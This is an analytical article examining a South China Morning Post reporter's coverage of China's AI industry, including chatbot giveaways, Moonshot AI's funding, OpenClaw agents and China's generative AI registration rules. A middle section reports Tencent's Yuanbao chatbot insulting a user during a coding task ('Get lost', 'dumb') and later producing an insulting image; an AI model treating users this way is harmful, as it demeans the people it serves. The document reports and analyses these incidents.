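# Iris Deng's reporting on China's AI industry for the South China Morning Post

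## Who Iris Deng is and what she writes about

Iris Deng is a senior technology reporter at the South China Morning Post, an English-language daily in Hong Kong. She joined the paper in 2018 and works from Shenzhen, the mainland city across the border where the internet company Tencent and the telecoms and chip maker Huawei are based. Her staff profile, Goldthread's *Iris Deng*, lists her languages as Cantonese, English and Mandarin and her subject as the technology and internet sectors of southern China. She focuses on smartphones, robotics, the hardware supply chain, and large companies such as Apple, Huawei and Tencent. She previously worked from Hong Kong, covering technology in mainland China and the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macau and nearby cities in Guangdong province).

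Deng often writes about artificial intelligence, which the profile doesn't list, because the companies she covers have turned to it. Her articles are news and features, so the forecasts and judgments in them come from the executives, analysts and officials she quotes.

Several technical terms recur in Deng's reporting. A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Tencent's Yuanbao. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code. An AI agent carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became so popular in China in early 2026 that the craze was nicknamed "lobster fever". Training builds a model from data, while inference is running the finished model for users. They have different hardware requirements,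 and some chip makers sell products for inference alone.

### How much of the beat is AI

The newspaper publishes a running feed of her work. In South China Morning Post's *Iris Deng* there are 50 articles dated from 31 December 2025 to 3 April 2026. Sorted by main subject, they divide like this:

| Main subject | Articles | Of which co-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and apps | 14 | 3 |
| AI rules | 1 | 0 |
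| AI chips | 3 | 0 |
| Robots | 7 | 1 |
| Phones and memory chips | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 13 | 2 |

AI in the narrow sense accounts for 18 of the 50, a little over a third. Some placements are debatable. An earnings preview for Tencent and Alibaba is listed under AI developers because its theme was AI spending, while a McKinsey survey of AI use among Hong Kong office workers is under "other". Reclassifying cases like these would put the total between 17 and about 20. The "other" row covers very different subjects, including bitcoin forecasts, a new BYD car battery, drone zones in Shanghai and a tax fine for the operator of the shopping platform Pinduoduo.

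The share of her articles about AI was also rising. Before 16 March, 11 of 39 were about AI. From that date on, 7 of 11 were, including four about products or disputes connected with OpenClaw. These three months are an unreliable guide to the share since 2018 or for the rest of 2026, because the period was short and included both the OpenClaw "lobster" craze and a Lunar New Year in which Chinese companies gave away cash and gifts to win users for their chatbots.

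Eight of the 50 carry at least one other byline, most often Wency Chen, Coco Feng or Ann Cao. A shared byline does not show which reporter had the source, so it is not enough to credit her with a scoop.

Deng kept publishing after the last date in the feed. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei Technologies* topic feed includes an article of 8 April, written with Ann Cao, about a cluster of 10,000 AI accelerator cards that Alibaba had put into service. The newspaper's *IDC* topic feed has two articles she wrote alone in May. On 3 May she wrote about smartphone suppliers looking for new business in humanoid robots. On 17 May she reported a warning from industry experts that fields such as healthcare and aerospace may be too "high risk" for autonomous agents.

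### Where her facts come from

Much of her reporting starts from company announcements. When Oppo launched its Find N6 folding phone in March 2026, she reported the company's claim that a new hinge made the crease in the screen "virtually imperceptible". Such an announcement is good evidence of what a company is selling and how it wants buyers to see the product, but it isn't evidence that the crease is hard to see, which someone outside Oppo would have to check.

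Published accounts are stronger evidence, since a listed company answers to regulators and shareholders for its figures. Deng's 1 April article on UBTech, a robot maker listed in Hong Kong, drew on the company's 2025 results, which showed revenue of 820 million yuan (US$119 million) from full-size humanoid robots, up from 35.6 million yuan the year before. The headline describes a 23-fold jump in robot sales, but the revenue line covers robots "and related services", so UBTech did not necessarily sell 23 times as many machines.

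For figures on whole industries, she uses government statistics. On 16 March she reported, from the National Bureau of Statistics, that China had made 143,608 industrial robots in January and February, 31 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. The article also gives the total for those months of 2025 as 91,088, which would make the increase 58 per cent. Both percentages may be sound, and they probably differ because the bureau revises the set of firms it surveys and calculates growth on a comparable basis. The data cover only production, so they don't show how many of the robots were sold or put to use.

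Where no official count exists, market research firms supply estimates, but these can conflict, as Deng's articles on humanoid robots in January 2026 show. On 9 January she reported Omdia's estimates of shipments in 2025. AgiBot, of Shanghai, shipped the most, with 5,168 robots, followed by Unitree, of Hangzhou, with 4,200. AgiBot's share was nearly 38 per cent, which implies a world total of about 13,600. A week later she reported an estimate from a rival firm, Counterpoint Research, that 16,000 robots were installed worldwide in the same year. Installations should not exceed shipments, apart from some stock left over from the year before, so the two firms must differ in what they count or how they estimate it.

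On 19 January Deng, Coco Feng and Wency Chen reported a third figure, from "a person with knowledge of the matter", who said Unitree had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. That is almost a third above Omdia's figure, and enough to put Unitree ahead of AgiBot in first place. If anything, the insider's count was stricter than Omdia's, since it covered only full-body models that walk on two legs.

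An insider may have seen Unitree's own books, which a research firm usually has not. But nobody outside the company can check the insider's figure, and Unitree was preparing to list its shares, so people close to it had a reason to want a high number in print. The safest conclusion is the one both sources support, that Unitree's total was far higher than those of Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics. The article of 19 January compared the insider's figure with Omdia's estimates of 150 robots for each of those three companies. Mixing two kinds of source in one comparison is normally a weakness, but it does no harm here because both figures for Unitree, 4,200 and 5,500, are far above 150. The January articles do not settle whether AgiBot or Unitree led the market.

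Anonymous sources are often more reliable about the direction of a change than about its size. For an article on 20 January about the shortage of memory chips, a supply chain source told Deng that the phone maker Xiaomi had cut its 2026 shipment forecast by "between 10 and 70 million units" from an earlier target of 180 million. That range runs from about 6 per cent, an ordinary adjustment, to nearly 40 per cent, a crisis. Her sourcing was firmer six days later, when she and Wency Chen described an internal speech by Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, based on accounts from staff who attended. Those staff could corroborate one another on what Ma announced, but not on whether the product would work.

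Deng bases some of her stories on other news outlets' reporting. At the turn of the year she reported that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops LLMs, had raised US$500 million. *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026), The Star's republication of her article, credits the news to the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, which broke the story citing an internal letter by Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. Moonshot declined to comment. The article is therefore firm evidence that LatePost published the claim, but it doesn't independently confirm the funding. Deng makes this clear to readers by crediting LatePost throughout, and the headline ends in the word "report".

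SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI, one of China's leading 'AI Tigers,' raises $500M* (2026) dropped the credit to LatePost. It named the South China Morning Post as the first to report the deal and described Yang's letter as one "seen by the SCMP". Deng's article had said that paying users grew 170 per cent month on month between September and November, but SiliconANGLE gave the figure as 170 per cent since the launch of a model that had come out only in November. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* correctly called the story a LatePost exclusive. Anyone who read both SiliconANGLE and LatePost might think that two newsrooms had confirmed the letter, when only one had.

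Deng also gathers some of her material in person. In early January, she interviewed a merchant named Cai Zhaojie in Huaqiangbei, a Shenzhen district with a wholesale electronics market often described as the world's largest. Memory chip prices were climbing as global supply tightened. "We're looking at high asking prices, but no buyers," Cai said. Later that month, she and Ann Cao reported that another trader was listing a pair of 32-gigabyte memory sticks at 6,878 yuan (US$990), almost five times the September price.

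Nobody in an office in Hong Kong or New York could have done this reporting from press releases. It showed that sellers were quoting prices at which they sold little, which a price index would miss. But the sample was small, and two traders can establish what a stall was asking on a given day but not what Xiaomi or Lenovo pays under a supply contract.

### The newspaper and its owner

The South China Morning Post, first published in 1903, is owned by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, which features heavily in the news the paper's technology desk covers. When the deal became public, people worried mainly about Beijing's influence. Cendrowski (2015) discussed this concern in the Fortune article *Yes, Alibaba’s Newspaper Deal Was Political*, which opens with stories the newspaper had run about Xi Jinping three years earlier. Alibaba's ownership also raises a commercial concern for AI reporting,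 because the company develops AI and designs its own AI chips. It also competes with Tencent for chatbot users, and both companies ran Lunar New Year giveaway campaigns in 2026.

Alibaba also owns a stake in Moonshot. Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot* cites Alibaba's annual report as showing that it paid roughly US$800 million for about 36 per cent of the company. That figure dates from 2024, and later funding rounds may have diluted the stake. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* lists both Alibaba and its rival Tencent among Moonshot's backers.

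Deng's articles disclose the tie. In her Moonshot story, the sentence "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post" directly follows the mention of Alibaba as an investor. The same sentence appears in her April 2026 article about a new technology committee at Alibaba under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, which confirms that Alibaba still owned the newspaper then. The disclosure is the newspaper's practice rather than Deng's personal habit. Her colleague Jiang used the same sentence in *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion*, which covered an earlier round led by Alibaba.

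The disclosure is fairly thin. Readers of the Moonshot story learn that Alibaba, the newspaper's owner, was an existing shareholder in the start-up, but not that it had taken more than a third of the company. The newspaper describes its own standards in general terms. South China Morning Post's *Our Company* promises "intelligent, balanced and trustworthy content" and calls the Post Hong Kong's English-language newspaper of record, but it sets no rule for how editors should handle a story about Alibaba or one of its competitors.

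Tencent is in the headline of 11 of Deng's 14 articles on AI developers and apps. That is enough to be explained by her beat, since Tencent is based in Shenzhen and her profile names it as a company she covers. Several of the 11 were awkward for Tencent, including one about its chatbot insulting a user and one about a complaint by OpenClaw's creator that it had copied his work, but she also gave plenty of room to its product launches and investment plans. Alibaba owns the newspaper, and its ownership could still shape what she covers. A fair test would compare how readily the newspaper reports embarrassing news about Alibaba and about Tencent, which would require reading her colleagues' articles as well.

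## Her reporting on the companies that build Chinese language models

Tencent began 2026 well behind in consumer chatbots. In the second week of December, ByteDance's Doubao had 155 million weekly users and DeepSeek's app had 81.56 million, while Tencent's Yuanbao was in third place. Deng cited these figures from the data firm QuestMobile in an early January article, which The Star reprinted as *It’s HAL out there*. Most of her reporting on AI developers that winter covered Tencent's attempts to catch up, first by paying people to try its chatbot and then by offering them AI agents.

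### The Yuanbao giveaway

Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, described a social feature inside Yuanbao called Yuanbao Pai in the New Year address to staff that Deng (2026) and Wency Chen reported on 26 January. The feature was meant to keep people coming back. Tencent was already testing it, and Ma asked employees to try it and help debug it. Users could invite friends from WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, into a group with the chatbot. LongPort described leaked screenshots suggesting that users would later be able to watch films together there.

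Other outlets' accounts of the speech fit with hers. Sun (2026), writing for the business site TMTPost, quoted Ma as saying that Tencent's style was "to move forward steadily, step by step". Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone* reported that Ma admired how Alibaba had connected its Qwen assistant to its other services and criticised ByteDance for building Doubao into phone operating systems. In 2024, the South China Morning Post reported, citing two people who attended that year's address, that Ma wanted new growth from games and social media.

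The day before the 2026 article, Tencent announced that Yuanbao would give away 1 billion yuan (US$144 million) in digital red packets, the electronic form of the cash envelopes people exchange at Lunar New Year. A user could win 10,000 yuan. The campaign began on 1 February, and many people woke to find their WeChat groups full of Yuanbao links.

In an article the next day, Deng explained that Tencent wanted to repeat the success of WeChat Pay, and reported that analysts doubted subsidies would work in such a crowded market. Sun (2026) recalled in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway* that red packets turned WeChat into a serious payment service almost overnight in 2015. Those red packets taught people to use the product because recipients had money in a WeChat wallet and friends to send it to, whereas collecting cash from Yuanbao taught them very little about what a chatbot is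 for. Ma Jinnan (2026) predicted in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations* that a crowd of passers-by would "grab the red envelopes and leave".

On 4 February WeChat stopped Yuanbao links from opening directly inside the app, citing "user feedback and complaints". Deng and Coco Feng reported this as a blow to the campaign, under a headline that played on Tencent being blocked by its own product. The conflict within Tencent was smaller than the headline suggested. Particle News' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28, Expands to Hema and Tmall* reported that WeChat also blocked share links from Alibaba's chatbot, and WeChat's public relations director wrote that "we treat everyone equally", according to Tiger Brokers' *Tencent Wrongly Accused! Users Mistake Yuanbao for Insurance Platform, Demand Refunds*. Whatever the motive, blocking its own chatbot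 made it easier for Tencent to defend blocking a competitor's.

By then Tencent was no longer the biggest spender. Alibaba had committed 3 billion yuan to Qwen, according to the Asia Society. On 10 February ByteDance announced a giveaway of more than 100,000 technology gifts, and Deng reported that they included robots and drones, along with red packets of up to 8,888 yuan. In *China's AI Giveaway War*, Osawa also lists electric cars and 3D printers among the prizes.

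The block did not stop Yuanbao from growing. Its daily users rose from 20 million in early February to 50 million on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve, according to data from the research firm AICPB that Pan and Goh reported for Reuters. Yuanbao might have grown faster without the block, but "a blow" was too strong a description. According to Tiger Brokers' *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival*, Tencent announced on 18 February that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily and 114 million monthly users. The daily figure matches AICPB's, but it is from the busiest day of a cash giveaway.

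John Choi, an analyst at Daiwa quoted by MoonFox, thought user retention would be the main measure to watch. All three big apps lost daily users after the peak, and Pan and Goh reported that Yuanbao's numbers fell most sharply once its campaign wound down. Qwen lost the fewest, and its 22 million daily users on 21 February were still more than double the under 10 million it had at the start of the month.

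QuestMobile's data also showed Qwen gaining users. Nomura's *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026), a monthly tracker of app use, put Qwen's daily users at 5.7 million in January and 38 million in February. In March Doubao still had about twice as many monthly users as any other Chinese AI app, but Qwen had grown fastest since January, according to Sinolytics.

One likely reason is that Alibaba paid people to do something with its chatbot. A user could tell Qwen "I want to order a milk tea", choose from nearby shops and pay without leaving the app, as Michigan Public (2026) described. Even so, the 22 million figure may overstate Qwen's success, because Alibaba's vouchers were still valid on 21 February. Many of the newcomers also barely used the app. Average daily time on Qwen dropped from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to between 3 and 5 minutes at its height, according to Morgan Stanley figures in LongPort's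 *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* The analysts' doubts in Deng's article of 2 February have held up well for Yuanbao but were at least partly wrong about Qwen.

### The chatbot that told a user to "get lost"

Yuanbao had already been in the news that winter for its rude replies to a user. On 2 January, a user of the social platform RedNote posting as Jianghan shared screenshots and a screen recording of a session in which Yuanbao was asked to debug and change some code. The replies included "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?", and one called a request "dumb". Jianghan wrote that this happened twice within two hours and that the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language.

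Tencent apologised the next day in the comments under the post. In the article that The Star reprinted, Deng reported that the company blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and promised an internal investigation. Tencent also said it had found no evidence in its logs that a human wrote the replies, which some people on Chinese social media suspected. The post had disappeared by Monday morning, though copies kept circulating. The article exaggerates when it compares a few rude sentences about code to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on a spacecraft's crew.

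Of Deng's articles on AI developers that winter, this one comes closest to addressing the safety of the models themselves. It doesn't answer the main technical question of why a model would produce the insults, and Tencent's explanation covers only who wrote them. Yuanbao offered both Tencent's own Hunyuan and DeepSeek's R1, but the article doesn't identify which was running or quote any outside researcher. "Low-probability" is hard to interpret without a rate. If 20 million people a day each received five replies, a fault affecting one reply in ten million would occur about ten times a day.

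The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1382*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, matches Deng's account of the date, the coding task and Tencent's response. It uses "stupid" where she uses "dumb", probably because of a difference in translation. The entry relies on one Business Insider article, and Deng's account is fuller because it includes the second outburst and the deleted post. Software classified the incident for the database as unintentional and as "exposure to toxic content". The entry also lists RedNote among the AI systems involved, although RedNote only hosted the screenshots.

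TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet IThome, reported that multiple users had shared such exchanges, and its article included the insult "jerk". Deng described only one user. The difference could be due to other people reposting Jianghan's screenshots, or there could have been more cases, which would make the fault more common than Tencent implied.

In February, a user in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a personalised New Year picture, requested several changes, and received an image containing insulting words, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*. The explanation was again a model anomaly. Deng had written in January that there were no previous reports of Yuanbao insulting anyone. Within weeks there were two, and both users had been asking for revisions. That hints at a common cause, perhaps that the model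 had learned from writing in which people lose patience, but two cases are too few to establish one.

### Moonshot's US$500 million

Deng's only source for the Moonshot AI funding round was LatePost. It reported that the venture capital firm IDG Capital invested US$150 million, that the round valued Moonshot at US$4.3 billion, and that the company held more than 10 billion yuan (US$1.4 billion) in cash.

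The news passed from LatePost to the South China Morning Post to SiliconANGLE, and then to Digital Today in South Korea, which credited SiliconANGLE. All four outlets relied on one internal letter by Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. TMTPost's *China's Kimi Completes $500 Mln Funding Round* (2025) comes closest to a second source, since it cited a person familiar with the deal as well as the letter. It also dated Yang's announcement to Tuesday, while Deng's article dated it to Wednesday.

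The growth figures need more caution than the funding. Growth of 170 per cent a month in paying users, compounded from September to November, would be more than a sevenfold rise. This may be true, particularly from a low base, but the article does not give the starting number. The Star's copy of the article also mentions a US government evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model and, in the same sentence, says the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several benchmarks. A reader could take those results as the government's findings, but the sentence does not attribute them to anyone.

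Later funding rounds make the deal itself hard to doubt. Sacra, which profiles private companies, lists a US$2 billion round in May 2026 at a valuation of US$20 billion, and a US$3.5 billion round in July at US$35 billion. Investors putting in that much would normally have checked what earlier shareholders had paid. Moonshot also seems to have spent the money as Yang intended. TechNode (2025), also relaying LatePost, reported that the money would pay for chips to train the next model, K3, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July. By then the company's annual recurring revenue had passed US$300 million, KrASIA reported.

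Yang wrote in the letter that Moonshot was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term", and Deng added that the company had not ruled out a listing. But by September, according to Sacra, Reuters was reporting that Moonshot had confidentially filed to list in Hong Kong. In November the Wall Street Journal described a corporate restructuring to prepare for the listing.

### Three paths

On 21 February, with the holiday campaigns mostly over, Deng published a feature headlined "China's AI crossroads: 3 divergent paths in the race for dominance". It opens on a January afternoon at a sports centre near Tencent's headquarters, where employees have gathered for a party with celebrity guests. First they hear "a round of sober self-reflection" from Ma, whose annual address gives Tencent's 115,000 staff a rare view of the leadership's thinking. The newspaper's public feed carries only this opening, which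 does not name the three paths. They may be the strategies of individual companies, since the feature starts with Tencent, but that is a guess.

Kyle Chan also divided the field into three in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, though the two sets of divisions may not match. Chan argues that Chinese developers care less than American ones about reaching human-level AI, and compete instead on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more from fewer chips, for example by storing a model's numbers in a less precise format that takes up less memory. Adoption means giving models away so that developers around the world build on them. Physical integration means putting AI into phones, cars and robots.

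Later events support Chan on efficiency. Gordon (2026) reported in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. However, Chan concedes that some of the performance of Chinese models may come from training on the outputs of American ones.

The companies take different approaches to adoption. According to Gordon, by April Alibaba and Zhipu AI had released some of their newest models as closed models, at least at first, and both were raising prices. Moonshot, by contrast, released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Other Chinese companies have resisted physical integration. In January Ma criticised ByteDance's phone, whose assistant operates apps on the owner's behalf, and Chan notes that such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat.

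Chan's scheme leaves little room for the competition for ordinary chatbot users inside China, the contest Deng covered most closely that winter. A list of three also doesn't show how many companies are competing. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong developers.

### OpenClaw and Tencent's spending

In March Tencent launched QClaw, an agent based on OpenClaw that runs on a personal computer and takes instructions from WeChat on the owner's phone. On 18 March Deng reported that QClaw was available as a mini-program, a small app that opens inside WeChat, and that users could transfer files to their computers through it. Six weeks earlier WeChat had been blocking Yuanbao's links. Gordon wrote that a related product, ClawBot, appears as a contact in WeChat, making OpenClaw available to more than a billion monthly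 users, though that figure doesn't measure how many of them use it.

Tencent's enthusiasm had annoyed OpenClaw's creator, who publicly complained of copying. On 16 March Deng reported that Tencent and its cloud unit had become sponsors of the project. Her evidence was the sponsor list on OpenClaw's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where Tencent appeared alongside OpenAI and Baidu. Anyone could check the list, which makes it better evidence than a company statement, but it doesn't show whether the complaint was fair. Open-source licences generally permit copying, so the dispute was probably more about manners and costs than law.

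ClawPro followed on 2 April, in a public test version for companies. It lets an employer set up agents from templates, choose which models they run on, manage security settings, and track how many tokens they use. Tokens are the small units of text that models process and providers charge for. An agent can use a great many of them on a long task, so companies have good reason to track them. Deng attributed the promise of easy deployment to Tencent.

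The largest commitment came at a media briefing on 18 March. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, disclosed that the company had spent 18 billion yuan (US$2.6 billion) on developing new AI products in 2025, and Deng reported its pledge to double its investment in AI products and models in 2026. Tencent spent 7 billion of the 18 billion in the fourth quarter alone, an annual rate of 28 billion. Doubling the 2025 total to 36 billion would raise spending by less than a third from that rate.

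The 18 billion yuan is only part of Tencent's spending on AI. By Gordon's figures, Tencent's capital expenditure, which includes data centres, was 79 billion yuan in 2025, compared with 123 billion at Alibaba. Tencent's full-year accounts for 2026, due in 2027, should show whether it kept the pledge. In November, CNA's *China's AI race is heating up. Can Tencent hold its ground?* (2026) still described Tencent as under growing pressure from rivals and start-ups, with WeChat and its games business as possible advantages.

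## Her reporting on China's rules for generative AI

The chatbots in the 2026 giveaway campaigns all had to pass the same regulatory step before opening to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require this step, and Deng takes it as given in her articles on chatbots.

### What the Interim Measures require

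The Measures cover any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that use the technology only internally, so a bank can run a model for its own staff without registering it. Providers must keep their output in line with "core socialist values", obtain training data lawfully, and respect copyright and personal information. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It is unclear whether this duty applied when Yuanbao insulted a user in January 2026, because rude output is not clearly illegal.

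The CAC's April 2023 draft was harsher than the final version. It required generated content to be true and accurate and made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. No LLM developer could have complied literally, because LLMs generate plausible text that is sometimes wrong. The final version instead calls for "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content and replaced specific fines of up to 100,000 yuan with a reference to existing laws. Teng (2023) reported in Hong Kong Free Press that experts considered the 24 final rules a diluted version, meant to encourage Chinese developers while keeping firm censorship.

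Registration applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", wording broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. A provider with its own model submits a safety assessment and applies through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC decides. The Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, a technical document of February 2024, explains what the assessment involves. The provider puts at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

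The process is lighter for an app that calls someone else's filed model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. Its operator registers only with the local office. Under either process, a live product has to display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Officials call the national procedure "filing", but it is in substance an approval, as newspapers usually call it.

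### How many services have passed

The first batch, in August 2023, consisted of 11 LLMs. The CAC disclosed them among about 110 registered "deep synthesis" algorithms, a wider category that includes tools for making deepfakes, according to MLex's *Approval of large-language models by Chinese regulator* (2023). The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles* cites a Reuters count of more than 40 in total by early 2024. The CAC's own figure for December 2023 was 64, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. Reporters probably added up the batches they knew about and missed some.

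The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its first full list, of 117 services, in April 2024. Later totals appear in China Daily, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The newest total is in the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| By | Services filed with the national CAC | Apps registered with local offices |
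|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| April 2024 | 117 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| August 2025 | 538 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures in the first column are consistent with one another. The 302 services at the end of 2024 and the 446 that MLex reported for 2025 add up to 748, and adding the newest batch of 133 to August's 1,112 gives 1,245. A figure of 309 for November 2024 has also circulated, but it does not fit, because a running total cannot fall to 302 a month later. The 309 may include a few locally registered apps.

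These figures count services, and a company can build several services on one model. The January 2024 batch already included both models and applications, according to the headline *China approves 14 large language models and enterprise applications* (Jiang, 2024). The register of deep synthesis algorithms is separate and much longer. One batch that Feng reported had 487 entries, more than the whole list of generative AI services at the end of 2024. The totals are also cumulative, so they don't show how many services are still running.

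New filings rose from 48 in January and February 2026 to 133 in September and October. Enforcement may be one reason. A CAC campaign against the misuse of AI also targeted companies that had skipped registration, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*. In the campaign's first phase, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than seven times the number of services and apps on the two lists combined in August. Some of the 14,000 may have been registered, but the lists probably cover only a small part of the AI products on offer.

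Local offices registered 520 apps in the first ten months of 2026, slightly more than the 497 services that the national office accepted. In 2025, they registered 330 apps, fewer than the 446 services accepted nationally. More of the newcomers are now building on another company's model.

### The 230 million users

In late 2024, Deng's *China's generative AI users reach 230 million* reported an estimate of how many people were using generative AI services at the end of June that year. The estimate came from CNNIC, the state-run internet statistics agency. Baidu's Ernie Bot was the most used product, with a share of 11.5 per cent, followed by ChatGPT with 7 per cent and Google's Gemini with 3.8 per cent. Deng noted that the two US services were not officially available in mainland China.

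That makes the ChatGPT and Gemini figures the most surprising in the article. If the shares are of generative AI users, as her wording suggests, about 16 million people were using ChatGPT and nearly 9 million were using Gemini. Some of them may have been mistaken about which product they were using, because Chinese companies were selling imitations of ChatGPT under its name.

Deng mistakenly wrote that the total of 230 million amounted to "one in every six users in the world's biggest internet market". It is about one in five of China's 1.1 billion internet users (21 per cent), and about one in six of its 1.4 billion people (16.4 per cent).

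CNNIC's later figures confirm that it calculates the penetration rate as a share of the whole population. It counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025 and put the rate at 42.8 per cent, according to ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026), which implies a base of 1.41 billion. The rate would have been 53.5 per cent of the 1.125 billion internet users reported for that month in TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026).

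Other articles repeated the error or made new ones. NDTV's *China Leapfrogs In The Global AI Race With Over 230 Million Users* credits the South China Morning Post and repeats that "every sixth internet user" in China was using such a product. ForkLog's *AI User Base in China Reaches 230 Million*, also based on Deng's article, has the correct "one in six Chinese citizens". Baidu Tech Salon's *China’s Generative AI Landscape 2024* gives the right percentage but 2.3 billion users, far more than the population of China, probably because the writer mistranslated a Chinese unit that stands for 100 million. Deng's error is milder because she gives the 230 million correctly and only understates how common generative AI was among internet users.

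The figure Deng reported differs more from one her own newspaper had published earlier in 2024. *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs*, by her colleague Jiang, relayed an estimate from the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen. Cui's account of a later CAC report describes the 600 million as registered users. If so, a person with accounts on three chatbots would count three times, and someone who signed up and never came back would still count. CNNIC was trying to count people, so the figure Deng reported is the better guide to how many Chinese people used generative AI.

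The number has since tripled. ECNS reported growth of 141.7 per cent for 2025, which implies a total of about 249 million at the end of 2024, hardly more than in June of that year. CNNIC's *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025) put the total at 515 million in June 2025, more than double the figure six months earlier. DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, and its app passed 30 million daily users worldwide within 20 days, which probably explains much of the jump. The latest count, for the first half of 2026, is more than 700 million, or over half the population, according to Wang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026).

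People still mostly use the technology as Deng described. Nearly two-thirds of users in her article asked it questions, and Wang puts the share at 76 per cent for 2026. Ernie Bot lost its lead, and by December 2025 it was no longer among the top three chatbots.

### The fines for fake chatbots

On 6 February 2026 Deng reported that SAMR, China's market regulator, had fined companies for passing off their products as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. SIA, an Azerbaijani news site, republished the full text as *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology was fined 62,692.70 yuan (US$9,034) for a paid chatbot on WeChat that posed as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT. Hangzhou Boheng Culture Media was fined 30,000 yuan for a website that copied DeepSeek's fonts, icons and page design and charged for "local deployment", meaning a copy of the model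 on the user's own computer. A Beijing company was fined 5,000 yuan for using DeepSeek's name to promote similar software.

National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) gives the regulator's own account in English. It identifies the Beijing company as Aolande Information Technology, which had also paid for a high position in search results. It lists the same fine for the Shanghai company but translates the company's name, Shangyun, as "Entropy Cloud".

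SAMR's two largest fines, which make up 85 per cent of the total of about 658,000 yuan, were for other conduct. An engineer has to pay 360,000 yuan for downloading 15.88 gigabytes of an employer's code at home. Shanghai Qiaopin Network Information Technology has to pay 200,000 yuan for helping loan brokers pose as banks, using software that makes automated phone calls. Deng covered both fines near the end of her article.

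SAMR based all five penalties on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not the Interim Measures. That law prohibits confusing customers about who makes a product, false advertising and the theft of trade secrets. A company that imitated a well-known soft drink could also be penalised under it. Deng named the right law, but the headline places the fines "amid tightening AI governance", which could give the impression that officials were enforcing the AI rules.

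The amounts were also small. On the same day, Deng reported that the CAC had fined the video platform Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan over explicit live streams, about 1,200 times what the three imitators have to pay in total.

Her article omits an important detail. According to the translation in National Law Review, the fake ChatGPT passed its users' questions to OpenAI's real models through the company's API. The customers were wrong about who was selling the service, but the answers came from the kind of model they wanted. The seller was therefore reselling a product to people who were willing to pay for it but could not buy it directly, which fits ChatGPT's 7 per cent share in the CNNIC data. SAMR did not disclose the number of customers, so the case does not help to measure the demand.

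DeepSeek is legal in China and its chatbot is free, so the DeepSeek fakes are not evidence of demand for blocked services. SAMR described a wave of imitations in early 2025, just after the company became famous. The imitators' customers may have wanted a private copy of the model without knowing they could download one for free.

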